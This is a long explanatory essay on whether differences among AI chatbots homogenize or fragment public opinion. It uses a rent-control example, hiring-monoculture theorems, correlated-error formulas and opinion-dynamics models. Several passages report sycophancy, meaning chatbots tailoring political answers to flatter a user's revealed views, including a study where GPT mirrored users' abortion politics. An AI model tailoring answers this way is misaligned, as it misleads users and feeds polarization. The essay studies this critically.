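# Does diversity among AI models protect against homogenized beliefs, or only fragment them?

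## What homogenized and fragmented beliefs are, and how AI models could cause either

Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions in prose. Most people use them through chatbots built on the models, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. A few companies, called providers, train the leading models and offer them to hundreds of millions of users. Some researchers worry that public opinion may become more uniform if the models all give similar answers. There is also the opposite worry, that if the models answer differently and people pick the one that suits them, the public may split into groups with less and less in common.

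A left-wing tenant and a right-wing landlord might both ask a chatbot whether a city should cap rents. Part of the question is factual. The Kent Clark Center, which polls economists at universities such as Chicago and Stanford, collected comments on one rent-cap proposal. Steven Kaplan wrote that rent control reduces investment in existing and new housing, and Anil Kashyap wrote that a cap helps those who get locked in below market rates but raises costs for other renters. In support of rent control, *A dynamical system model of gentrification* (2024) cites research in which some rent control policies reduced displacement and a New Jersey study in which they helped prevent very steep increases, though it describes the balance of benefits and harms as far from settled. The rest of the question is about values, such as how much a sitting tenant's ability to stay matters against the interests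 of the owner and of people still looking for a flat.

Suppose every chatbot says that rent caps do more harm than good and that the city should build more homes. The tenant reads this in ChatGPT and the landlord reads it in Grok. If both move some way towards that answer, their views end up closer together. Suppose instead that the tenant's chatbot emphasizes displacement and the landlord's emphasizes lost investment. Each becomes surer of their own view, and they end up further apart. A single model can also divide them, because it may adjust its answer to what it knows or infers about the user. This is called tailoring, or sycophancy when the adjustment flatters the user's views, and it can give the tenant and the landlord opposite answers from the same product.

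Real chatbots show something of each pattern. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) gives the example of whether it is acceptable to ask a friend how much rent they pay. The model, Claude Sonnet 5, favoured "acceptable"; one user leaned that way and another leaned against. Both got a reply that offered to test their view rather than confirm it, and the study's scoring placed both replies on the model's side. This is a pull towards sameness, though only on a question of etiquette. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), which reports a test for the Washington Post, shows differences between models. Asked about Citizens United, the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that loosened limits on corporate election spending, OpenAI's model said it should be overturned, while Google's and Anthropic's presented both sides. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda,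 2026) found that one system, OpenAI's GPT, gave answers on abortion that mirrored whatever politics the user had revealed.

### Two kinds of change, and why they can happen together

Homogenization means that beliefs, or the ways people express them, become less varied across a population. Fragmentation means that groups come to differ more from each other and share fewer beliefs and sources. Both can happen at once, because people can become more alike within each group while the groups move further apart.

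A little arithmetic shows how. Let everyone rate rent caps from 0 to 10, and let the population consist of two camps of equal size. The variance, a standard measure of spread, divides exactly into two parts:

total variance = average variance within the camps + variance between the camps' averages

Suppose the tenants' camp starts with an average of 6 and the landlords' with 4, and the standard deviation inside each camp is 2. The within-camp part is 2² = 4. Each camp's average is 1 point from the overall average of 5, so the between-camp part is 1² = 1, and the total is 5. Some years later the averages are 7 and 3, and the standard deviation inside each camp has halved to 1. The within-camp part is now 1, the between-camp part is 2² = 4, and the total is still 5. Each camp has lost most of its internal variety and the gap between the camps has doubled, but a survey that tracked only the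 overall spread would show no change.

These numbers measure opinions about a policy, not affective polarization, which is dislike of the opposing party's supporters and can change even when views on rent don't.

Neither homogenization nor fragmentation is bad in every case. In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) worry mostly about sameness. They argue that groups solve problems better when members bring different perspectives and ways of reasoning, and that widespread use of the same few models wears those differences down. But they grant that too much diversity makes coordination and communication harder, and that a standard language can reduce bias against people who speak a nonstandard dialect. For the rent question, it seems to matter a lot which part is becoming uniform. If tenant and landlord both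 learn a correct fact about housing supply, that is ordinary learning, but if the supposed fact is false, they both make the same mistake. If they both absorb one provider's weighting of tenants against owners without noticing that there was a weighting, a difference in perspective has been lost.

### How a model comes to lean one way

A model's disposition, its tendency to answer some kind of question one way rather than another, develops in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across huge collections of text. Opinions that are common in the text influence the model, although how strongly is uncertain. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Rozado (2025) compared 20 finished conversational models with six "base" models that had only been pre-trained. The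 base models' text leaned slightly left. Rozado mentions Wikipedia, journalism and academic writing as possible causes, but notes that they probably make up only a small part of the training text, and leaves the question open. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that the text matters. It tested five ways of changing the prompt to shift models' political answers. Changing the prompt's language worked best, as one would expect if a model picks up different opinions from text in different languages.

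A base model is poor at conversation. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with a question about Germany. Providers therefore train it further on questions paired with good answers, and one or two thousand pairs can be enough to teach it to answer, according to Timoneda. Preference training comes next and uses people's judgments directly. In the standard version, the model produces four to nine answers to each prompt, and human raters rank them from best to worst. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and the provider then adjusts the first model until the second scores its answers highly. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so this training is also a source of sycophancy.

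Preference training may also strengthen a political lean. In Rozado's comparison, the conversational models leaned further left than the base models. He allows that this could be partly an artefact, since base models often produce incoherent text, which makes their lean harder to measure. Sourati and colleagues argue more generally that training favours patterns that are frequent and generalize easily, and smooths over rare ones. They also describe a loop in which people take up a model's phrasing and ideas and publish them, and the next model is trained on that text. Such a loop might end in knowledge collapse, where the range of ideas in circulation narrows because people rely on models that repeat the most common ones.

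Providers also write rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a "constitution", and raters apply rules of this sort when they judge answers. The finished chatbot may also have a system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places before every conversation), a classifier that blocks some requests before they reach the model, and a filter that alters answers before the user sees them. Outsiders usually can't tell which of these layers produced a given reply. If providers' training texts and methods overlap, their models will probably be similar. A provider can most easily make its model different by changing its instructions, which it can do overnight.

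Finally, a chatbot's answer depends partly on chance. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the chatbot normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the most likely token. The same question can therefore get a different answer on a second try, though often the wording changes more than the side the answer takes. When Schaul asked each model each political question five times, the shares of left-leaning and right-leaning arguments stayed fairly stable.

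### Where diversity can lie

Differences between providers' products are only one kind of diversity among AI models, and counting the products is a poor way to measure it. In a monoculture, many people or institutions rely on the same model, or on models that share components. Ten products built on one model are a monoculture, and ten separate models are nearly one if their errors are strongly correlated, meaning that they tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same way. To correct for this, researchers use an effective number, which is how many fully independent, or equally common, items would give the same diversity as the set they observe. For example, if one chatbot has 85% of users and three others have 5% each, a common formula (one divided by the sum of the squared shares) gives an effective number of about 1.4.

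A single model can also give diverse answers. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, asked six models for Swedish texts on 107 policy proposals, using 77 writing tasks such as essays, speeches and tweets. On the proposal that Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok 4.3 produced 12 texts mainly or wholly in favour, 25 neutral or balanced ones and 37 mainly or wholly against, and it refused three times. Another model classified the texts, and the human check of its classifications was still unfinished. The temperature was zero, so the variety came almost entirely from the tasks rather than from chance. Across many users, this variety keeps different arguments in circulation, but someone who asks only for a speech has no way of knowing that an essay might have taken the opposite position.

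The remaining kind of diversity is among one person's sources, which include newspapers, friends and search results as well as chatbots, so it depends partly on how much of their information comes from chatbots. In a Pew Research Center survey from August 2026, 15% of US adults said they got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). Another 20% did so rarely and 65% never, and 1% named chatbots as their preferred way of getting news. Even fewer adults, 8%, used chatbots for explicitly political purposes in October 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections, although about half used them for something (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports similar figures internationally,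 with 10% using chatbots for news weekly and 1% calling AI their main source.

So for most people a chatbot's answer on rent caps is still only one source among several, which should limit both the homogenizing and the dividing effect for now. But these surveys probably understate the models' reach, because they count people who knowingly ask a chatbot for news and leave out those who read model-written text elsewhere online or pick up a political slant while asking for help with an essay.

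### The dilemma

Rozado found a left-of-centre lean in nearly all the conversational models he tested, which date from 2024 or earlier. He argues that if most models share a slant, society may drift towards a single viewpoint and become worse at solving problems that need several. Uniform models could also divide people into those who accept AI answers as authoritative and those who see them as a tool of manipulation. But if models come to differ politically, users may choose the ones that reinforce what they already believe, and polarization may deepen. Rozado proposes that providers aim for accuracy on facts and neutrality on lawful questions of value.

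Rozado also thought that models with distinct politics would be easy to make, because fairly cheap further training can move a model left, right or to the centre. He tested two such models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, and both leaned as intended. Overtly political chatbots have since reached the public, and Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested two of them beside five mainstream ones and found their performance uneven. Such chatbots do not always lean as advertised. In Schaul's test, Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, gave a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one.

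Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, is more hopeful about choice, but he has a reservation. In Harrison (2025), *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, he says it seems good that companies might offer models with different political views because "it lowers the stakes": no company would dictate values to everyone, and people would feel less coerced. But he also asks whether it is a good thing if the AI you choose for its values "only tells you things you already believe".

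Hall's own research gives some reason to doubt that people would choose partisan chatbots. He and two colleagues had more than 10,000 Americans rate answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. People trusted the more neutral answers more, and Hall told Schaul that they preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their party. But rating an answer in a survey is very different from choosing a product for daily use, and Hall accepts that a neutral tone can subtly favour the status quo.

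### What the protective claim needs

The hopeful view is that diversity among AI models prevents uniform beliefs without dividing the public. This is true only if models differ on what matters, people encounter more than one model, and those encounters change their beliefs for the better. Each condition needs its own kind of evidence, and good evidence for one does not support the others.

There are signs that AI models give very similar answers to open-ended questions, but how much they appear to differ depends heavily on how they are asked. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire of 75 policy questions, along with real Swiss referendum proposals. The questionnaire produced the usual left-of-centre result, but on the referendums the same models were closest to the centrist parties. Two models that give very different answers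 to a questionnaire might therefore give a voter much the same advice on an actual proposal, such as a rent law, and the reverse could also happen.

Differences among models can either protect against homogenized beliefs or fragment them, depending on whether people use more than one model. Only surveys and usage records can show whether they do. If the tenant and the landlord each consult several models, they can get cross-cutting exposure, meaning contact with information or arguments from the side they don't favour. If each uses only one model they find agreeable, the same differences feed political sorting, in which people with different politics end up with different sources. Tailoring complicates this, since a landlord who asks three chatbots may get three answers fitted to landlords.

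The last link is about what happens in the reader's mind, and the evidence comes from research on news audiences and experiments with chatbot users. A change "for the better" can mean more accurate beliefs about the factual side of the rent question. Questions of value have no agreed right answer, so a reasonable test there is whether the landlord can now state the tenant's best reasons, whatever he concludes. He might also skim the opposing answer and forget it, or become more hostile to tenants.

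## The case against everyone relying on one model

Most of the theory about AI monocultures comes from research on hiring, where many employers screen applicants with software from the same few vendors. This research rarely covers chatbots or political opinions, but it describes fairly precisely what people can lose when they all rely on one source, and parts of this apply to beliefs too.

The familiar worry about monocultures comes from farming, where one disease can kill a whole field of identical plants. Similarly, one flaw in a shared program could harm everyone who uses it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared program can also make its users' combined decisions worse under ordinary conditions, even when it is more accurate than the judgment each of them would otherwise use.

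### Two firms and one shared ranking

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value, the same for both firms, but the firms see only an imperfect ranking. A firm can draw up its own private ranking or use an algorithm's. The private rankings are less accurate, but their errors are independent. The algorithm produces a single ranking, so if both firms use it, they see the same order with the same mistakes. The firms hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate on its list, and the second takes the highest candidate on its own list who is still available. Candidates always accept.

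Suppose three candidates, Ann, Ben and Cal, are worth 2, 1 and 0. The Mallows model, a standard way to generate imperfect rankings, divides a ranking's probability by a number φ for each pair of candidates in the wrong order, so a higher φ means more accuracy. Let φ be 1.75 for the private rankings and 1.88 for the algorithm. The formula comes from the paper, but these numbers are only an illustration. With these values, a private ranking puts Ann first 53% of the time, and the algorithm does so 55% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

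| | Rival uses its private ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its private ranking** | 1.202 | 1.191 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 1.235 | 1.198 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. So both firms adopt it and get 1.198 each, less than the 1.202 they would each have got if neither had adopted it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows every driver's journey.

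The algorithm raises the average value of the first hire from 1.355 to 1.395, but lowers that of the second from 1.049 to 1.000. With private rankings, the second firm forms its own opinion, so it may still spot Ann if the first firm underrated her. If both firms use the algorithm's ranking, the second takes the algorithm's second choice, and both miss Ann if the algorithm put her last. She goes unhired 15.6% of the time under the shared ranking, compared with 14.7% under private rankings.

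The general proof rests on two conditions. One is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about first place, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on that list. This gives the firm that hires second a reason to prefer its own list to a copy of its rival's. The other is that this firm does better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because a good candidate is then more likely to be left.

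Suppose an algorithm starts out exactly as accurate as the private rankings and gradually improves. At first, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own ranking. When the algorithm is almost perfect, the firm does better by using it too. At some accuracy in between, the two choices are equally good, so a firm does exactly as well when both firms use the algorithm as when only its rival does. But by the second condition, a firm using a private ranking would do better still if its rival also used one. Both firms would therefore gain if neither used the algorithm. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this, each firm has a definite reason to adopt it, but both are still worse off than if neither did.

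The theorem shows that a more accurate shared source can backfire, but not that it usually does. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, but for normally distributed errors, Kleinberg and Raghavan could prove them only for three candidates. In Plackett-Luce, another standard model of ranking, sharing has no effect. With 15 candidates and a different error distribution, a firm can gain by using the same ranking as its rival. The losses can also be small. The shared algorithm reduced total value by about 4% in one simple case and by less than half a percent in the example above.

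### Sharing parts of a model

Chatbot providers are more likely to share components, such as training text, than a whole model. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed the component-sharing hypothesis that systems built from the same parts tend to fail the same people. To test it, they divided how often every system fails the same person by how often this would happen by chance. For example, if three employers each reject half of all applicants independently, 12.5% of applicants will be rejected by all three. If the real figure is 25%, the ratio is 2. Any ratio above 1 counts as homogenization.

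They first tested the effect of shared data by training simple classifiers on US census records to predict whether a person had a job, whether they had health insurance, and how their income compared with the poverty line. In one condition all three classifiers learned from the same people's records, and in the other each learned from a separate random sample of the same size. Sharing records generally raised the ratio, both here and in two other datasets, though with exceptions. Average error rates were nearly identical in both conditions, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the difference.

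Shared foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks, gave mixed results. On photographs of celebrities, classifiers trained from scratch failed together more often than classifiers built on the image model CLIP, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicted. The team guesses that CLIP's much broader training kept the classifiers built on it from learning the quirks of one photo collection. The results with a language model fitted the hypothesis better. Failures overlapped most when developers left the shared model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top. But a method that left 99.92% of the model's parameters unchanged led to about as much overlap as one that retrained all of them.

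Knowing that two chatbots share a base model isn't enough to predict whether they will make the same mistakes, because that depends partly on what the providers do afterwards. The evidence here also comes from small classification tasks, which are very different from questions about rent caps.

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, a theoretical paper, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether several models trained on one dataset can avoid all failing on the same case. They distinguish two causes of failure. If a model failed because of randomness in training, retraining it can help. But if the dataset contains nobody from some small group, every model trained on it may misjudge that group, and only more data will fix this. Language models may well have a similar problem. If hardly anyone has written about rent caps in small towns, ten providers who train on the same web text will probably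 all have the same gap, and asking a chatbot the same question again won't reveal it.

### Why five models may count for one and a half

There is a simple formula for how much shared errors matter. Suppose a city council asks n chatbots by what percentage a rent cap would reduce new building, and averages the answers. Each chatbot's error has variance s², and the errors of any two chatbots have correlation r. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are n variances of s² each and n(n − 1) covariances of rs² each. Dividing by n² gives

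variance of the average = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

With independent errors, r is 0 and the variance is s²/n, so more chatbots always help. Otherwise the variance never falls below rs², however many chatbots the council asks. To find the effective number of chatbots, ask how many independent ones would give the same variance:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five chatbots whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.6 count for 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent ones. If each is typically wrong by 10 percentage points, the average of five independent chatbots would typically be wrong by 4.5 points. With r = 0.6, the average would typically be wrong by 8.2 points, and even infinitely many such chatbots would only reduce this to 7.7. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that, in general, a set of dependent sources is equivalent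 to a smaller number of independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine current models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones on one language task.

This effective number measures something different from the one for market shares. If five chatbots each had 20% of users, the effective number would be 5 by market share but could still be 1.5 by errors. The formula also covers only errors that vary from question to question. If every chatbot always overstates the damage from rent caps by 5 points, their average will overstate it by 5 points too.

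The same problem affects voting. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that majorities can be much more reliable than their members. His jury theorem assumes that voters choose between two options, one of them correct, and that each voter independently has the same probability, above 50%, of being right. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 100%. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right 68% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

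Now suppose voters are judging whether the city's last rent cap reduced building, and each believes a chatbot that is right 60% of the time. If everyone uses the same chatbot, the majority is right 60% of the time, no matter how many people vote. If a large electorate divides equally among five chatbots with independent errors, the majority is right 68% of the time, the same as if only five independent voters had taken part. That figure would be lower if the chatbots tended to make the same mistakes. Each voter needs to consult only one chatbot, because the errors cancel when the votes are counted, but voters whose chatbot was wrong still hold the wrong belief.

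Voters were never fully independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence and have similar ways of thinking. In a more realistic version of the theorem, larger groups still do better, but the improvement levels off. A huge group is right about as often as its shared evidence points to the right answer.

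### The critics' case, and where it falls short

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) partly defends monoculture. It examines three groups of objections, about exclusion, agency and information. Raghavan had also co-written the paper with the hiring theorem five years earlier.

The best-known objection is that monoculture shuts some people out altogether. The philosopher Kathleen Creel argues, in the abstract of a talk listed as MIT LIDS's *Ethics of Algorithmic Monoculture and Systemic Exclusion* (2025), that human mistakes vary, but someone judged repeatedly by the same model may be wrongly rejected in the same way each time. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how firms rank people. If three candidates apply for two jobs, one will be left out whether the firms share a ranking or use separate ones. If the rankings are completely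 random, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of missing out in both cases (2 of the 6 possible shared rankings, or 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate ones).

They accept that monoculture may leave out different people, and that this would be worrying if those people all belonged to one group. But whether monoculture makes that more likely depends on the algorithms. If every available algorithm put one group or another at the very bottom, using just one would guarantee that a whole group missed out. If none of them did, using just one would guarantee that no whole group missed out, while a mixture could still leave a whole group jobless by chance.

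Another version of the objection is that one fixed ranking determines in advance who gets a job, while some philosophers think fairness requires giving everyone with a claim some chance. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue on these grounds for adding some randomness. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a shared algorithm can include randomness too, and that better-qualified candidates may have stronger claims.

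There are at least two good replies to the counting argument. The 2022 paper on component sharing argues that missing one job does little harm, but being shut out of every job, school or loan does a great deal, because it makes a person unable to take part in society as an equal. So it matters who is left out and how often, even if the total never changes. The other reply is evidence from 4 million real job applications screened by one vendor's algorithms, which Bommasani, Bana and colleagues studied in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026). Of the people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would produce. Bommasani and colleagues add that applicants would have to apply widely to be sure that a human considered them.

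This shows repeated rejection in practice. But good, independent recruiters would also reject the same weak candidates more often than chance, so the figure alone can't distinguish shared mistakes from shared good judgment. Rejected applicants may also still find jobs. The figure therefore doesn't refute Hedden and Raghavan's claim about the total number of jobs, although that claim seems to mean little to someone whom one vendor's software has wrongly rejected ten times.

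Objections about agency apply both to a single evaluation and to many separate ones. When there is only one evaluation, people may learn to game it instead of improving. A system with many evaluations rewards people who have the resources to submit many applications. Hedden and Raghavan don't think these objections settle the question.

Hedden and Raghavan take the objections about information more seriously. Several independent algorithms together contain more information than one algorithm of the same quality, as in the jury theorem. They point to three limits on this advantage. Separate algorithms, like separate human recruiters, often make the same mistakes. Firms that would gain from an independent source have a reason to find one, which limits how bad a monoculture can get. And a monoculture could use an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines all the separate ones. In their simulations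 with 1,000 candidates, the ensemble led to the best hires, separate algorithms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. But they doubt that anyone would build the ensemble in practice, since it would require first collecting every firm's data and judgments.

### What a shared source stops people from finding out

Hedden and Raghavan consider perhaps the most compelling objection to be that relying on one model limits exploration. Imagine 1,000 people who choose in turn between two restaurants, each picking the one with the better record so far. If the better restaurant has a few bad nights early on, everyone may avoid it from then on, and nobody will discover the mistake. Suppose instead that the people are divided into groups that see only their own group's records. Some groups may be unlucky, but others will probably keep going to the better restaurant, and the combined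 records will show its quality. In simulations, the more groups there were, the less often society failed to identify the better option. Hedden and Raghavan also proved that separate groups always have the advantage over a long enough period.

Relying on one model can still leave room for exploration. Large platforms already experiment by sometimes showing less promising results, and a few users with unusual tastes can provide enough exploration for everyone. Scarcity also helps, because firms can't all hire the same top candidate and most have to try someone further down. In a simulation of hiring, separate algorithms still did better than an ordinary shared one, but an ensemble performed best overall.

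The worry extends beyond hiring to science. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated research teams searching for a good strategy, represented as a series of yes-or-no decisions. The value of one decision can depend on several others, so a team can get stuck with a strategy that no single change would improve, even though a much better one exists. Teams could experiment within their own specialism, copy a successful neighbour or ask an AI system for advice on some of the decisions.

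In the simulation, giving every team the same AI advice helped only if the teams used it moderately and the decisions it covered were fairly independent of their other decisions. Otherwise the teams settled on similar strategies too early and did worse in the long run. Advice drawn at random from several good options helped only under the same conditions, while advice fitted to each team's existing strategy helped much more widely. So a single system can preserve diversity if it adapts its answers to people's circumstances. The simulation doesn't support having a chatbot adapt its answers to what users would like to hear.

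### From hiring to beliefs

Hiring differs from forming opinions about rent caps in two ways. Only one firm can hire Ann, whereas any number of people can hold the same opinion. Hiring also has something like a right answer, because in the model, Ann is by assumption the best candidate, while only some opinions about rent caps can be right or wrong.

The two-firm paradox, in its original form, depends on scarcity. The whole loss came from the second firm having to move down a list it shared with the first. But when a landlord learns the correct figure for how much a rent cap reduces building, the tenant can learn it too. People who just want to know the truth therefore benefit if everyone switches to a more accurate model.

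The paradox can come back when people use their beliefs to decide something together. Suppose 101 voters are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all start relying on a new chatbot that is right 75% of the time, each voter is better informed, but the majority is now right only 75% of the time. No single voter has much reason to avoid the chatbot, since one vote rarely changes the result.

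This depends heavily on how independent the voters were before. If they had all got their views from five newspapers with independent errors, each right 60% of the time, the majority would have been right at most 68% of the time, and the chatbot would have helped the city as well as each voter. So a very good shared model can be better than a few mediocre separate ones, and the danger is greatest where a model replaces many different sources of knowledge, such as people's own experience of renting.

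If each voter consulted all five sources and believed the majority of them, each would be right 68% of the time, up from 60%. The voters would all believe the same thing, so the electorate would also be right 68% of the time, no better than if each person had used only one source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar effect of deliberation, which makes people more alike by giving each of them a wider range of sources. A survey would record this as homogenization, even though it is ordinary learning if the sources are good.

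The objection about exclusion is stronger for ideas than for jobs, because the number of jobs is roughly fixed and the number of arguments the public hears is not. If the only chatbot in use never mentions that rent caps can help children stay at the same school, there is no other chatbot to raise that argument. Hedden and Raghavan recognize that their defence works less well without scarcity. In their example of film awards, a shared ranking could give every prize to the same actor. They expect competition to limit this, because viewers would stop watching ceremonies with identical winners, and people who write with AI need to stand out from their rivals. That may be true of newspaper columnists, but a tenant who asks a chatbot a question in private loses nothing by coming to the same view as her neighbours.

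The problem of lost exploration in hiring also applies to policy, at least where people can observe the results. Suppose most cities take advice from one model, and it advises against some form of rent control because of a few discouraging early studies. Fewer cities will try the policy, so the evidence that could correct the model may never appear. Firms have to try lower-ranked candidates when the top ones are taken, but nothing similar forces a city to try an unpopular policy.

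The older analogy to crop monoculture also still applies. If everyone relies on one chatbot and its provider changes the instructions, the answers change for everyone at once.

Most of the mathematics doesn't apply to questions of value. The formulas for correlated errors need a true figure from which the models' answers can deviate, and the jury theorem needs a correct option. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers. If there are none, a tenant who puts great weight on staying in her home and a landlord who puts great weight on his property rights aren't making errors that could cancel out. Averaging their views produces a compromise, which may be worthwhile, but not a more accurate estimate. An ensemble is the best defence of monoculture on factual questions, but it is a poor one here because it would give everybody the same blend of values without making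 those values more accurate.

Variety can still be useful on such questions, but it needs a different justification. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) defines epistemic diversity as the range of valid answers, explanations or ways of reasoning that a model can produce for a question, and grants that more isn't always better. If a question has one right answer, there is little point in having several, though there may be several good ways to explain it. The paper also distinguishes epistemic diversity from equal representation of groups. A chatbot could give tenants and landlords equal space and still offer only one familiar argument for each, leaving out others that people on both sides already know.

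## Mathematical models of how sources shape the spread of opinion

A small calculation shows how much depends on who uses which chatbot. Put opinions about rent caps on a scale from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly in favour). Landlords average −0.4 and tenants +0.4, the two camps are the same size, and the standard deviation inside each is 0.25. Everyone then asks a chatbot about rent caps and moves part of the way towards its answer:

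new opinion = (1 − w) × old opinion + w × z

Here z is the position of the answer and w is the weight a person gives it. With w set to 0.3, a tenant at +0.4 who reads an answer at 0 moves to +0.28. That may well be too much for one conversation, but a smaller w produces a weaker version of the same pattern.

We can compare four arrangements. In the first, everybody uses one chatbot, positioned at 0. The other three have two chatbots, at −0.3 and +0.3. In the second arrangement, each person uses one of the two at random. In the third, landlords all use the one at −0.3 and tenants all use the one at +0.3. In the fourth, everybody consults both and moves towards the average of the two answers.

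| | Variance within camps | Variance between camps | Total variance | Gap between camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.0625 | 0.1600 | 0.2225 | 0.80 |
| One central chatbot | 0.0306 | 0.0784 | 0.1090 | 0.56 |
| Two chatbots, assigned by chance | 0.0387 | 0.0784 | 0.1171 | 0.56 |
| Two chatbots, sorted by camp | 0.0306 | 0.1369 | 0.1675 | 0.74 |
| Both chatbots, averaged | 0.0306 | 0.0784 | 0.1090 | 0.56 |

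If everyone moves 30% of the way toward the same point, the distance between any two people shrinks to 0.7 of what it was, and the variance of their opinions shrinks to 0.7², or 0.49, of what it was. If people are instead assigned at random to one of two chatbots, with positions at 0.3 and −0.3, the variance of the chatbots' positions is 0.09, which adds 0.3² × 0.09 = 0.0081 to the variance of opinions. If tenants all use the chatbot at 0.3 and landlords all use the one at −0.3, the average tenant moves from 0.4 to 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.37, and the average landlord moves from −0.4 to −0.37.

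Random diversity therefore preserves very little. The total is only 7% higher than with one central chatbot, because differences between chatbots are scaled by w when they reach people's opinions, so the variance they add is scaled by w². Even if the two chatbots held the most extreme possible positions, −1 and +1, the total would be 0.199, below its starting value.

Sorting preserves much more of the spread in opinion, but all of the extra spread lies between the camps. Inside each camp, opinions narrow exactly as much as they would under a monoculture. The share of total variance due to the gap between the camps rises from 72% to 82%.

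Consulting both chatbots and averaging them has the same effect on the spread of opinion as consulting one central chatbot. This counts slightly against the hope that people will protect the variety of public opinion by checking several sources. People who check both may still be better informed, like the voters who consulted all five sources.

### How far sorting can go

In the table, even sorting narrows the gap between the camps. That is because these two chatbots are more moderate than their users. The general rule is

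new gap = 0.7 × old gap + 0.3 × distance between the chatbots

so sorting widens the gap only if the chatbots stand further apart than the camps do. With chatbots at −0.6 and +0.6, the gap would grow from 0.80 to 0.92. Partial sorting has a partial effect. If three quarters of each camp use the congenial chatbot in the original example, the gap is 0.65, halfway between the random and the sorted result.

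If people keep returning to the same chatbot, everyone ends up at 0 when there is one central chatbot. With two chatbots, everyone ends up at −0.3 or +0.3, and the total variance is 0.09 whether people are split between them at random or choose by camp. But with a random split, tenants and landlords have the same average opinion, and half of each camp disagrees with the other half. If people choose by camp, every tenant disagrees with every landlord, and everyone agrees with their own side.

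The spread also doesn't measure where opinion ends up. If the single chatbot's position were +0.2 instead of 0, all the variances would be the same, but both camps would move 0.06 further towards supporting rent caps. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) studies this kind of shift in a more complex setting, where an AI system with a fixed bias rewrites the opinions people pass to each other.

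The example is heavily simplified. In it, people move towards a number without hearing any reasons, they give a distant source as much weight as a near one, and no position is correct. The chatbots also never change, although in practice providers may retrain them on users' reactions. Researchers have built mathematical models that include some of these missing parts for decades, mostly to understand how people influence each other.

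### When people ignore distant opinions

Early theories of social influence had trouble explaining why people disagree. If everyone keeps taking a weighted average of everyone else's opinions, with fixed weights, the group reaches consensus. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson wondered "what on earth one must assume" to end up with two camps instead.

One answer is that people stay partly attached to their first opinion. *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) describes a model by Friedkin and Johnsen in which each person mixes their starting opinion with the current opinions of others. In one example, four people start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 and finish at 60, 60, 75 and 75. They end up closer together, but they would all agree only if those who hold on to their first opinions had started out agreeing. In the rent example, repeated use of one chatbot would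 therefore probably not bring everyone all the way to 0.

In Hegselmann and Krause's bounded confidence model, each person at every step adopts the average of all opinions within a fixed distance of their own and ignores the rest. They simulated 625 people with random opinions between 0 and 1. When the distance was 0.01, 38 different opinions remained; at 0.15 there were two camps, and at 0.25 there was consensus.

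The two camps form even though nobody ever moves away from anyone. People at the extremes have neighbours on only one side, so they move inwards and bunch together. The two bunches then attract people from the thinly populated middle. Eventually the bunches are further apart than the threshold, and from then on the two sides ignore each other.

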